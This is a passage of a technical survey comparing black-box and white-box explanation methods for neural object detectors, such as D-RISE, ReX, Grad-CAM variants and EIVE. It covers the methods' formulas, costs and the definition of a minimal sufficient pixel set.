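# Comparing black-box and white-box explanations of object detectors: methods and metrics

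## What is an explanation of a detection?

An object detector is a model, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry, called a detection, consists of a class label such as "dog", a bounding box (an upright rectangle around the object) and a confidence score. An image classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image. Engineers use detectors in self-driving vehicles, medical imaging and workspaces that people share with robot arms, where a wrong or missing box can lead to injury. The box and score don't show why the network produced them.

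Explanation tools are meant to show why a detector made a detection by marking the pixels that led to it. Many such tools now exist. They work in quite different ways and can mark different pixels on the same image. Choosing between them requires a way to compare them, which means being clear about what a detector outputs and what counts as an explanation of that output.

### What a detector returns

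The short list of detections comes at the end of a longer process. The network first produces a large number of candidate boxes, most of them useless. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, the paper that introduced the explanation tool D-RISE, write each candidate as a vector:

d = [L, O, P]

Here L holds the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box, O is an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains an object of any class), and P is a list of probabilities, one for each class. With 80 classes, each candidate has 85 numbers. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, give no objectness score, so O is omitted.

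The number of candidates can be very large. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of the YOLO family of fast detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. One of the model's two output branches produces 8,400 candidates per image. A confidence threshold removes the low-scoring ones, but clusters remain, because a dozen candidates may mark the same dog with almost the same box. To merge them, the software needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap.

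That measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / (area(A) + area(B) − area(A ∩ B))

The textbook chapter *Anchor Boxes* treats each box as a set of pixels, so IoU is the Jaccard index of the two sets. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *VerifIoU* (2024), a paper on the robustness of detectors, gives an example in which boxes of area 6 and 9 share an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. The measure is stricter than it looks. If a copy of a 100 by 100 pixel box is shifted 20 pixels to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Shifting the copy 20 pixels down as well lowers the IoU to 0.47, although most people would still say that both boxes surround the same object.

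Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to remove duplicate detections. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, discards every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the remaining candidates until none are left. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) applies it to a small face-finding example with an IoU limit of 0.3. Sixty raw detections pass the score threshold, and NMS reduces them to two, one exactly on the centre of a face and the other within a couple of pixels of a face's centre.

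Most, but not all, detectors built on convolutional networks still work this way. By default, YOLO26 uses its other output branch, which its developers trained to give one prediction per object. This branch returns at most 300 detections per image and needs no NMS. Jocher and colleagues note that the branch with 8,400 candidates is still available and is usually slightly more accurate. The two branches of the same trained model can return different boxes for the same image, so researchers comparing explanation tools have to state which branch they used.

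### Why a detection is harder to explain than a classification

Most explanation methods began with classifiers, which produce a single number to explain, the probability of the predicted class. A method can trace that number back through the network, or hide parts of the image and record how the number changes. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such methods can only explain a scalar, and a detector has no obvious one.

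An image usually contains several detections, and each needs its own explanation. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method made for classifiers, to one person in a group, it highlighted everything of a similar category in the image, so the result could not explain that one detection. Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Explain Once*, built a tool that ranks the pixels for all detections in an image together. They found that when boxes overlap, the important pixels of a small object tend to be included in the explanation of a larger object behind it, and they addressed this by treating the boxes as separate layers.

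Each detection also has two parts to explain, the label and the box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras et al., 2024) calls them the "what" and the "where", and they may depend on different pixels. In one D-RISE example, a detector labels an umbrella correctly but draws the box too large. Comparing the explanations of the predicted and correct boxes shows that the umbrella's handle caused the error. An explanation of the label alone would have missed this.

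Masking causes the most awkward difficulty. To test whether some pixels matter, a tool can hide them, usually by painting them black or grey or by blurring them, and run the detector again. A classifier still gives the same class a probability, perhaps a lower one, but a detector may return no box that corresponds to the original. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) states formally that, unless every pixel is visible, the original detection is in general not among the candidates that the detector returns. New boxes can also appear. Kelly and colleagues report that after part of a "person" box is hidden, the detector can return a "person" together with a new box of another class.

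NMS makes this worse, because it can turn small changes in score into abrupt changes in the output. If two overlapping candidates score 0.90 and 0.88, NMS keeps the first. A mask that lowers the first score by 0.03 and leaves the second unchanged reverses their order, so the detection appears to move even though the network's response has hardly changed. Andres and colleagues add that the threshold and NMS also complicate gradient-based tools, because working with these filters requires deeper knowledge of the model's internals.

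Every tool that masks images therefore needs a rule for deciding which of the boxes detected in the masked image, if any, is the original detection. D-RISE takes the box most similar to the original in position, class and objectness. Kelly and colleagues follow the box that best matches the original label and ignore boxes that newly appear. No rule is neutral. For example, if a box shrinks to half its size but keeps its label, a rule that compares only labels counts it as the same detection, while a rule that requires an IoU above 0.5 counts it as lost.

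### Saliency maps and pixel sets

Explanation tools produce either a saliency map or a set of pixels. A saliency map, also called a heatmap, scores every pixel by its importance to the model's output, and software usually displays it as a coloured overlay running from blue to red. A set instead includes or excludes each pixel. It must usually be sufficient, meaning that the model still gives the same output when all the other pixels are masked.

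*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the pixel set for classifiers and presents ReX, a tool that searches for such sets. In the definition, each pixel either keeps its original value or takes a masking value chosen in advance. An explanation is a set of pixels whose original values are enough for the classifier to give its original answer, with no superfluous pixels in the set. In the paper's experiments, the sets ReX returned covered 3% to 5% of the image on average, and less than 1% for a photograph of a ladybird.

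A saliency map ranks the pixels by importance but does not mark where the important ones end, so a reader who wants to know how much of the dog the detector needed has to choose a cut-off. A pixel set comes with a cut-off that has been tested on the model, but it gives no information about the pixels outside it, which may be just as useful. An image often contains more than one sufficient set. Kelly and colleagues show a case in which a foot alone is enough for the label "person", although the whole body is in the picture and a human would more likely have picked the face. The foot is a correct explanation, but it does not show whether the face would also have been enough.

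Clutter also affects the forms of explanation differently. For a photograph of shelves full of bottles, Kelly and colleagues found that EigenCam-YOLO, a white-box tool that produces heatmaps, marked almost the whole image as important. Their own tool returns one pixel set per detection. They describe comparing the two directly as challenging, because one must first convert the heatmap into a pixel set, and the conversion method will affect the result.

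Two saliency maps are not automatically comparable. Chockler and colleagues observe that existing tools for explaining classifiers define an explanation differently. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one image and displays that model's weights. RISE, the forerunner of D-RISE, averages the classifier's response over random masks. GradientSHAP produces positive and negative values, so a pixel can count against the output. A score of 0.8 means something different in each of these maps, and a shared colour scale would hide the difference.

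### Black-box and white-box access

Tools also differ in what they need from the detector. A black-box tool uses only inputs and outputs, submitting altered images and recording the boxes the detector returns. A white-box tool reads the network's internal layers or its gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an earlier value changed slightly. Black-box tools work across architectures and on detectors whose internals are secret, but they usually have to run the detector many times for each explanation. White-box tools tend to be faster but limited to particular architectures.

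Papers differ on where to draw the line between black-box and white-box tools. Chockler and colleagues reserve "black-box" for tools with no access to architecture, gradients or other internals, and "white-box" for tools with free access to any layer. They call a tool "grey-box" if it uses something the model's owner may or may not choose to expose, such as the gradient. Their example is Integrated Gradients, a well-known method for classifiers. Petsiuk and colleagues have no middle category. They mention two earlier methods whose developers called them black-box because they work on any differentiable classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues object to the name because both methods need the model's weights and gradients. Andres and colleagues also count gradients as white-box access. This simpler convention makes Integrated Gradients white-box, though Chockler and colleagues would call it grey-box.

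*Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the model rather than the explanation tool. In this usage, a short decision tree is a white-box model because a person can follow it. Every deep network is a black box, and so are all modern detectors, including those that a white-box tool explains.

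"Black-box" also covers more than one level of access, because interfaces differ in what they return. D-RISE compares full lists of class probabilities, which some commercial services may not release. Chockler and colleagues note that a proprietary classifier may return only its top class, and Andres and colleagues mention BODEM, a tool designed for detectors that return only the coordinates of objects.

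### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of any form can be good in two senses, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper's worst case is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that someone will reoffend. The paper is about language models, but its distinction applies equally to images.

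Petsiuk and colleagues averaged their saliency maps over all the sinks that a detector had found in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and saw high importance just above the bounding box. The tap is usually there, and the annotators had not included it in the sink. If the detector does find sinks by their taps, a map that highlights the tap is faithful, though it looks like a mistake to someone who expects the basin. A map that highlighted the basin instead would look right but would mislead anyone trying to predict what the detector does with a sink that has no tap.

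*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately for two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. Attention maps from people who had done the same task without knowing anything about the models scored higher on faithfulness than saliency maps made from the models. The paper suggests that the saliency methods capture the detectors' features poorly and that the detectors may pick out information much as people do. The result is not enough to conclude that plausible maps can be trusted to be faithful for detectors in general, since it also depends on how the study scored faithfulness.

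### The missing correct answer

In the sink example, the evidence that the detector uses the tap is a set of maps from D-RISE, an explanation tool, and there is no independent record of what the network relied on. COCO's annotators marked where the sinks are, which is enough to grade the detector but not the explanation. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that make the label true in the world from the features that actually influence the model's prediction, which may include spurious correlations. An explanation should match the second set. That set is very hard to establish for natural photographs, because testing a feature's influence by removing it means putting something else in its place, and the replacement may itself affect the prediction.

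Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) identify the same obstacle in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. *PIEDet* (2026), which proposes a detector with built-in explanations, argues that the faithfulness of a saliency map made after the fact is difficult to guarantee, because the map comes from a procedure separate from the detector's own decision.

Researchers have no ground truth for which pixels a detector really used, so they evaluate explanations with substitute metrics. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counts more than 400 metrics in 41 families. A common approach is to check how well an explanation reproduces the model's output, but they warn that contradictory explanations can get similar scores on such a test. Comparing a D-RISE heatmap with a pixel set for the same dog therefore requires converting both to one form, then scoring them without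 this ground truth.

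## How do black-box and white-box tools explain a detection?

A tool's access to the detector affects its running time, whether it can explain one detection separately from the others, and whether it explains the box as well as the label.

### D-RISE: random masks

D-RISE hides random parts of an image thousands of times and assigns importance to the pixels that were visible when the detector still made the same detection. Petsiuk and colleagues took the masking procedure from RISE and changed what the tool measures after each mask.

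D-RISE makes a mask by randomly filling a small grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, with ones and zeros, each with a probability of 0.5. It then enlarges the grid until it is one cell wider and taller than the image, smoothing the borders between cells. Finally, it crops an image-sized piece at a random offset so that the cell borders don't fall in the same place every time. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some areas visible, blackens others and dims the pixels in between.

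The detector then processes the masked image and returns a set of candidates. D-RISE compares each candidate d_j with the target detection d_t, using the vector of box coordinates L, objectness O and class probabilities P:

s(d_t, d_j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × (P_t · P_j) / (‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖) × O_j

The first factor measures how well the boxes overlap. The second is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. The third is the candidate's objectness. Petsiuk and colleagues explain only confident detections, so they set the target's own objectness to 1 and leave it out of the formula. For a detector without objectness scores, they omit the third factor.

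Because the formula multiplies the factors, one low value makes the whole score low. A candidate with an IoU of 0.9, a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9 scores 0.77. If its box shifts and the IoU drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.26, even though the label matches as well as before.

The best match among the candidates becomes the weight of mask M_i, and the saliency map H is the weighted sum of all N masks:

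w_i = max over j of s(d_t, d_j)

H = w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2 + … + w_N M_N

In a D-RISE map, a pixel's total is higher if the masks that showed it tended to preserve the detection. Even an irrelevant pixel gets a large total, because it is visible in about half of the masks, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful.

The target can be any box and label the user chooses, even one the detector did not output. The user sets the objectness and the probability of the chosen class to 1, then generates a map. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a backpack that the detector had missed. The map highlighted the backpack's straps, which suggests that the network had picked up useful features and that the failure came at a later step, possibly in non-maximum suppression.

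D-RISE produces one heatmap per detection from boxes with full class probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues define its score as the maximum similarity to the target detection among the candidates that exist before thresholding and suppression. If an interface returns only the final detections, D-RISE has less information, because a weakened detection disappears instead of scoring slightly lower.

With 5,000 masks on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics card, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, or 14 and 34 milliseconds per mask. These times cover all the detections in an image, since D-RISE can compare the same masked outputs with every target. A finer grid shows smaller details but needs more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues' maps made with 30 by 30 grids contain more speckles.

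### ReX: a guided search

Random masking uses many runs to test areas that have nothing to do with the object. ReX, a tool Chockler and colleagues built for image classifiers, uses each test result to decide what to hide next.

ReX first cuts the image into four rectangles at random positions. Four parts have 15 non-empty combinations, and the classifier's label for the whole image is already known, so ReX tests the other 14. For each combination, it covers the rest of the image with the masking value and checks whether the classifier still gives the original label.

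Each part then gets a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the number of parts in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it and has no superfluous parts. A part that is sufficient by itself gets 1. If the left half of the image is necessary and sufficient, the two parts on the left get 1/2 each and the two on the right get 0.

The ReX paper's formal definition and worked example both use the size of the sufficient combination, but its pseudocode gives a different formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of masked parts. A reimplementation that follows the pseudocode would give each of the two parts in the left-half example a value of 1 instead of 1/2, because hiding either part in the full image already changes the label.

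ReX next divides each responsible part into four smaller ones and repeats the test. If two parts work only together, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, and then swaps them. The search stops when a part contains fewer than 10 pixels, when all the parts have the same responsibility, or when it reaches the user's limit on the amount of work. Equal responsibility can arise when the object sits in the centre and every quarter holds a necessary piece of it. ReX then starts again from a different partition.

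The position of the first cuts affects the result, so ReX repeats the search from many random partitions. It divides each part's responsibility evenly among its pixels and adds up each pixel's share across the partitions. Chockler and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. One partition gives a crude map, while more partitions produce two peaks, one on each side of the person. After 100 partitions, the peak around the rear tyre dominates, though the other remains. The number of partitions chosen therefore affects what a reader would take to be the explanation.

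The search relies on the assumption that important pixels lie inside important parts. The assumption would fail for an important pixel surrounded by unimportant ones if the part containing them never passed a test. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially in images made to deceive a classifier, but report not encountering it in practice.

ReX ranks the pixels and extracts a sufficient set from the ranking. It needs only the predicted label, not its probability, so it requires less access than D-RISE. In the worst case, the number of classifier runs grows in proportion to 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of parts per division, n the number of pixels and N the number of initial partitions. With s fixed at 4, doubling the number of pixels at most doubles this bound. Actual searches are much shorter because ReX drops parts with no responsibility.

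### YO-ReX: all the boxes at once

Applying ReX to a detector one object at a time multiplies the work by the number of objects. Kelly and colleagues avoid this with YO-ReX, which appears as ANON-ReX in their preprint.

YO-ReX divides every detected box into parts and builds masked images that reveal the same part of each box. One image might show the upper-left quarter of every box and hide everything else, so one detector run tests a quarter of every object. The tool tries single parts first, then pairs and larger combinations only if needed.

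YO-ReX also prunes more aggressively than ReX, which calculates the responsibility of every part before discarding those with none. YO-ReX stops at the first combination of parts that restores the original labels, discards the rest of each box and continues searching inside what is left. The explanation therefore comes from the first sufficient combination it finds, which can be a foot for "person", even if a smaller explanation exists elsewhere in the box.

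Two other design choices limit what YO-ReX can explain. It searches only inside the original boxes, so it could not show that a detector used the tap above a sink, which lies outside the sink's box, whereas D-RISE could. The acceptance tests in its pseudocode also compare labels but not coordinates, so an explanation shows what is enough for the detector to report a dog, but little about why the box ends where it does.

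Kelly and colleagues measured cost by counting detector queries, and compared YO-ReX with a baseline they had made from ReX:

| Detector | Objects in image | ReX baseline | YO-ReX |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 10 | 2,071 | 271 |
| YOLO | 20 | 3,864 | 321 |
| SSD | 10 | 2,069 | 483 |
| SSD | 13 | 2,338 | 522 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 | 530 | 170 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20 | 4,358 | 751 |

YO-ReX returns one pixel set per detection and needs labels and boxes, but no class probabilities. In the paper's table, it reduces the number of queries for ten objects by a factor of 7.6 for YOLO and only about 3 for Faster R-CNN, compared with the factor of 10 given in the abstract. For crowded scenes, the more useful result is that going from 10 to 20 objects adds only 50 queries for YOLO.

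### Eigen-CAM: one map for the whole image

White-box tools usually begin with a convolutional layer inside the detector. This layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels or feature maps, each responding to a visual pattern. The values in these grids are the layer's activations.

Eigen-CAM looks for the main pattern in the activations. Suppose the layer has K channels. The tool writes the activations as a matrix A with one row for each grid position and one column for each channel, and factorises it by singular value decomposition:

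A = U Σ Vᵀ

map = A v_1

Here v_1 is the first column of V, also called the first principal component. It is the single weighting of the channels that accounts for the largest share of the activations. The tool multiplies A by v_1 to get one number per grid position, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Eigen-CAM does not use a class, box or confidence score in its calculation, so a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle gets one map for both detections. If the dog produces much stronger activations, the bicycle may look unimportant even though the detector found it with high confidence. The map describes a layer, not a particular output, whereas a D-RISE map for the bicycle explains that specific detection, so the two maps show different things.

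Kelly and colleagues used EigenCam-YOLO, an open-source version of Eigen-CAM for YOLOv8, because the version of Grad-CAM for YOLO they knew of was proprietary. Eigen-CAM needs the activations of one layer but no gradients. It takes one run of the detector and one matrix factorisation, however many objects the image contains. The user must choose the layer, and this choice can change the map.

### Grad-CAM adapted to detectors

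Grad-CAM ties the map to an output. The user picks a number y that the network produced, such as the score for "dog", and one backward pass gives the gradient of y with respect to every activation in a chosen layer. Grad-CAM averages these gradients within each channel k to get a single weight, and uses the weights to add up the channels:

α_k = (1/Z) × sum over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU(sum over k of α_k A^k)

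Z is the number of positions in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The averaging step suits a classifier, but in a detector it discards the position the detection came from. If a channel responds to people and gets a large weight, the explanation highlights every person in the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an extreme case in YOLOv3, where Grad-CAM amounts to displaying one feature map that contains the values for other detections as well as the target. This is why their Grad-CAM map for one person in a group also highlighted the others.

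Later tools keep the positions. ODAM, as Yamauchi and colleagues describe it, multiplies the gradient maps by the feature maps. In its basic form, the calculation is:

map = ReLU(sum over k of (∂y/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k)

The symbol ⊙ means that each gradient multiplies the activation at the same position. A second person now adds little to the map unless the activations there affect the first person's score. SSGrad-CAM and SSGrad-CAM++ also add spatial information to Grad-CAM and its successor, Grad-CAM++. Researchers who report a "Grad-CAM" baseline for a detector should therefore say which version they used, since the original may not explain an individual detection.

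All these tools produce heatmaps and need both activations and gradients. The maps are coarse. If the chosen layer has a 20 by 20 grid and the image is 640 by 640 pixels, each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The tools need little computation, with one forward and one backward pass per detection. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) reports times between 0.16 and 0.25 seconds per object for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ODAM on five detectors, using Nvidia RTX 3090 cards.

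### DExT: separate maps for the label and the box

D-RISE combines the label and the box in one similarity score, so its map does not show which of them a pixel affected. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022), in *DExT*, separate them. Their toolkit makes five maps for each detection, one for the class and one for each of the four numbers that define the box:

e_class = E(x, l_k)

e_xmin = E(x, x_min), and likewise for y_min, x_max and y_max

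Here x is the image and E is a gradient-based explanation method that takes the image and one output number. For the class, that number is the logit l_k, the raw score of the winning class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. For the box, DExT first converts the detector's predicted offsets into normalised image coordinates, so that each gradient refers to the position of a box edge.

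The toolkit offers several choices for E. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and blocks negative gradients at the network's ReLU units. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, and DExT combines it with each of the other two. All of them calculate gradients at the pixels, so their maps are finer than Grad-CAM's.

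Padmanabhan and colleagues tried the toolkit on SSD, Faster R-CNN and EfficientDet-D0. For some images, the EfficientDet maps for the box coordinates visibly matched the corresponding sides of the box. The Faster R-CNN maps showed a sharp checkerboard pattern. A map can therefore reflect the network's architecture as well as evidence about the object, and the viewer can't easily tell the two apart.

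In one case, EfficientDet labelled a dog as a cat. The maps highlighted parts of the dog and some background stripes along its body, and Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the detector had detected a long, cat-like tail. This is an interpretation of the maps. Hiding the stripes and running the detector again would test it directly.

DExT also qualifies the D-RISE paper's claim that gradient-based tools cannot explain missed objects because there is no output to start from. Padmanabhan and colleagues studied an SSD model at early stages of training, when it returned no final detections. They identified the output units that produced the detection in the fully trained model and calculated gradients from the same units in the earlier versions. This works because the network computes values for its candidates even when it reports none of them, but someone has to choose which candidate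 to explain.

The access DExT needs depends on the explanation method, E. Integrated Gradients needs only what Chockler and colleagues call grey-box access. Guided Backpropagation needs white-box access under any convention, because it changes how gradients pass through the network's layers.

The compute required varies just as widely, and some gradient-based explanations need a lot of it. Guided Backpropagation needs one backward pass per map, or five per detection. Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients multiplies that number. With 20 noisy copies and 50 steps along the path, for example, the five maps would take 5,000 backward passes, the same as the number of masks in a standard D-RISE run.

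### PhaseWin: a faster greedy search

A pixel that contributes little on average can still be decisive once certain others are visible. Several recent tools therefore reveal an image one region at a time, at each step adding the region that helps most given those already visible. One of these, Visual Precision Search (VPS), published in 2025, scores a selection of regions by how well they support the detection by themselves and how much the detection weakens when they are removed.

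The method is slow because every step tests all the remaining regions. With 50 regions, a complete search tests 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 selections. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 2,549 detector runs for VPS, which fits two runs per selection, one for each term. With 100 regions, the search needs 10,100 runs, so doubling the number of regions makes it take about four times as long.

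PhaseWin keeps the VPS scoring function and shortens the search, which it divides into phases:

1. Test every remaining region and add the best one, called the anchor.
2. Compare the other regions' gains with the anchor's. Put regions above a fixed fraction of it on a shortlist, discard those below a smaller fraction, and leave the rest for a later phase.
3. Retest only the leading candidates on the shortlist, within a window of 16 regions (or 32 if the image has 100), and add those that still help.
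4. End the phase early if the gains become small compared with the most recent reference gain.

On COCO images with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words, PhaseWin cut the average number of runs from 2,549 to 537 for 50 regions, and from 10,100 to 2,853 for 100 regions. These figures are close to the main claim that PhaseWin needs about 20% of the original computation. With another model, Florence-2, the reduction was only about 14%, from 2,548 runs with VPS to 2,184 with PhaseWin.

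Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the score is submodular, meaning that a region adds less to it the more of the image is already visible. PhaseWin's shortcuts work best with such a score, because a region that adds little now will add even less later and the search can safely drop it. Florence-2 behaves in nearly the opposite way, with regions adding more when other regions are visible. The paper's theoretical guarantee also assumes a submodular score that never falls as regions are added, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the actual score does not strictly satisfy this. The speed-up therefore has to be measured separately for each detector.

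PhaseWin outputs an ordered list of regions, which software can display as a heatmap. It needs the boxes, classes and scores that the model returns for altered images. Xiang and colleagues call VPS a black-box method, and PhaseWin needs nothing more from the model than VPS does, since both use the same scores.

### VX-CODE: patches that matter together

VX-CODE, which Yamauchi and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, is a similar search with a different motivation. They argue that scoring pixels individually overlooks evidence that works only in combination, and they turn to game theory for a way to describe it. The patches of the image become players, and the reward f(S) for a set of visible patches S is the D-RISE similarity without the objectness factor. The Shapley value of patch i is its average contribution over all possible sets of other patches:

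φ(i) = sum over S of P(S) × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

P(S) is a weight that depends on the size of the set S. The interaction between two patches is the value of the pair treated as a single player, minus the value of each patch when the other is absent. The interaction is negative if both patches carry the same information, so a search that accounts for interactions avoids collecting duplicates.

Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible because even a coarse grid of 8 by 8 patches has 2^64 possible sets. VX-CODE replaces the Shapley average with a single difference, f(S) − f(∅), which compares the chosen patches with an empty image. At each step it adds the group of r patches that raises the reward most. Yamauchi and colleagues state in their supplement that they do not aim to approximate Shapley values, and that the VPS search is essentially similar to their own patch insertion. VX-CODE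 is therefore more accurately described as a greedy search that can try several patches together.

The group size r matters when no single patch has much effect by itself. For one photograph of a mug, the search with r = 1 did not select the rim and handle early, while the searches with r = 2 and r = 3 selected them sooner.

VX-CODE can run in two directions. Patch insertion starts with an empty image and adds the patches that best restore the detection. Patch deletion starts with the full image and removes the patches whose loss weakens the detection most. For a detected surfboard, insertion selected the board and the surrounding sea, while deletion selected only the board. Both results can be right, because the patches that best restore a detection may differ from those whose removal weakens it most. Comparisons between VX-CODE and other tools should therefore state which direction was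 used.

The tool converts the ordered patches into a heatmap. The first patch gets a value of 1. In the insertion version, each later patch gets 1 minus the reward reached before it was added, so if the first three patches bring the reward to 0.8, the fourth gets 0.2 regardless of how much it adds. In the deletion version, each later patch gets the reward that remained before that patch was removed.

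VX-CODE uses smaller patches for smaller objects, with a grid of 24 by 24 if the box covers at most 1% of the image, 16 by 16 up to 20%, and 8 by 8 above that. For small objects, Yamauchi and colleagues also assume that distant regions contribute little. This assumption about context is usually reasonable, but D-RISE does not make it.

Like D-RISE, VX-CODE needs access to candidate boxes with class probabilities, and Yamauchi and colleagues describe it as treating the model as a black box. The computation required rises steeply with r. On a full 16 by 16 grid, a search with r = 1 makes 32,896 evaluations, while a search with r = 2 has 32,640 pairs to try in the first step alone. To reduce this, the search forms groups only from the 30 patches that score best individually, and it returns to single patches after choosing the first 10%. For r = 2 with the detector DETR, these shortcuts reduced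 the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds on an RTX A6000 card.

### EIVE: attention inside a detection transformer

DETR and its relatives, the detection transformers, already contain something that resembles a saliency map. They hold a fixed number of vectors called object queries, each of which can turn into one detection. In every layer of the part called the decoder, a query collects information from the image by cross-attention:

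A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Q holds the query vectors, K holds a vector describing each image location, and d is the length of these vectors. Each row of A sums to 1 and gives the share of one query's attention assigned to each location. EIVE, a tool by Xiang and colleagues, turns these rows into an explanation.

For a given target, EIVE selects the query whose final prediction fits best, measured by the probability of the target class multiplied by the IoU with the target box. It follows this query through the decoder's six layers and weights each layer by how well its intermediate prediction fits the target. It then combines the layers' attention maps using a weighted arithmetic mean, which keeps regions that stand out in only some layers, and a weighted geometric mean, which is high only where the layers agree. The final map is the square root of the product of the two means, rescaled to between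 0 and 1.

Xiang and colleagues applied their method to ordinary pretrained models, so it does not require a specially built detector, even though they call it "end-to-end". They also offer an optional training step that rewards attention in and near the annotated boxes. A detector trained this way will tend to produce maps that concentrate on the object, partly because the training rewarded it for doing so.

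A more basic reason to doubt attention as an explanation is that an attention weight shows how much a query took from a location, but not whether the detection would have changed without it. Earlier layers also mix in information from elsewhere in the image, so a location does not correspond simply to one image patch. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone often fails to reflect the basis of a classifier's decision. They therefore follow one query across several layers, which makes the map more stable but does not test whether the marked pixels affect the output.

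EIVE produces one heatmap per detection. It needs white-box access to the decoder's attention weights and intermediate predictions, and works only on DETR-like models. Its advantage is speed. Xiang and colleagues timed it against other tools on COCO images, leaving out the detector run that produced the original detections. These are their times in seconds per object:

| Tool | DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO |
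|---|---|---|---|
| EIVE | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ODAM | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| D-RISE, 2,000 masks | 18.0 | 42.4 | 55.7 |
| VPS, 50 regions | 63.0 | 110.9 | 118.3 |

On DETR, a 50-region VPS search took three and a half times as long as D-RISE, although it needs only about a quarter more detector runs (roughly 2,550, compared with 2,000 for D-RISE's 2,000 masks). One likely reason is that D-RISE can prepare all its masks in advance and process them in large batches, while VPS's greedy search must finish each step before starting the next.

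Times per object can also make D-RISE look slower than it is, because it can use one set of masked images to explain every detection in a picture, while a greedy search such as VPS has to start again for each object. For a photograph with ten objects, running DETR on 2,000 shared masked images would take about 18 seconds in total, while ten VPS searches would take more than ten minutes.

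## When is a set of pixels sufficient for a detection?

Turning a heatmap into a sufficient set of pixels requires an exact definition of "sufficient". One exists for image classifiers, but applying it to detectors also requires deciding what counts as recovering the detection.

### The definition for classifiers

In their formal definition of an explanation, Chockler and colleagues give every pixel a switch, set to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. A single output variable, O, equals 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked image the same class as the original image, and 0 otherwise. With every switch at 0 to begin with, a set of pixels S is an explanation if it meets two conditions:

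1. Switching on the pixels in S, and no others, makes O equal to 1.
2. No strict subset of S (a set that lacks at least one of its pixels) does the same.

If N is the classifier, x the image and x_S the image with only S visible, the conditions are:

N(x_S) = N(x)

N(x_T) ≠ N(x) for every strict subset T of S

The first line is the sufficiency condition and the second is the minimality condition. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same two conditions to medical classifiers and calls a set that meets both a "minimal sufficient pixel set".

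Under this definition, if the classifier gives a completely masked image the same class as the original, the only explanation is the empty set. For example, if the masking value was black and the classifier labelled a plain black rectangle "crow", every crow photograph would have an empty explanation.

A stricter definition would require the visible pixels to guarantee the output whatever values the other pixels took. Researchers who analyse models with formal logic use this definition and call such a set an abductive explanation. *MiSS* (2026), a paper on classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, points out that this condition can't be checked by querying a black-box model, because the hidden part of the input has infinitely many possible values. Its tool instead varies the hidden part at random and requires the predicted class to stay the same with at least a chosen probability. Chockler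 and colleagues rejected the stricter definition for images because it gives much less intuitive results. Under their definition, a set of pixels is sufficient only for a particular image, model and masking method.

### Minimal and smallest

A set of pixels is a minimal explanation if it is sufficient for the label and no proper subset of it is. It need not be the smallest such set in the image. Suppose that a classifier recognises a dog from its head alone, and also from its tail and paws together, but not from the tail or the paws separately. The head is a minimal explanation, and so are the tail and paws together, because removing either the tail or the paws loses the label. A tool that returns the larger of these two sets has still met the definition.

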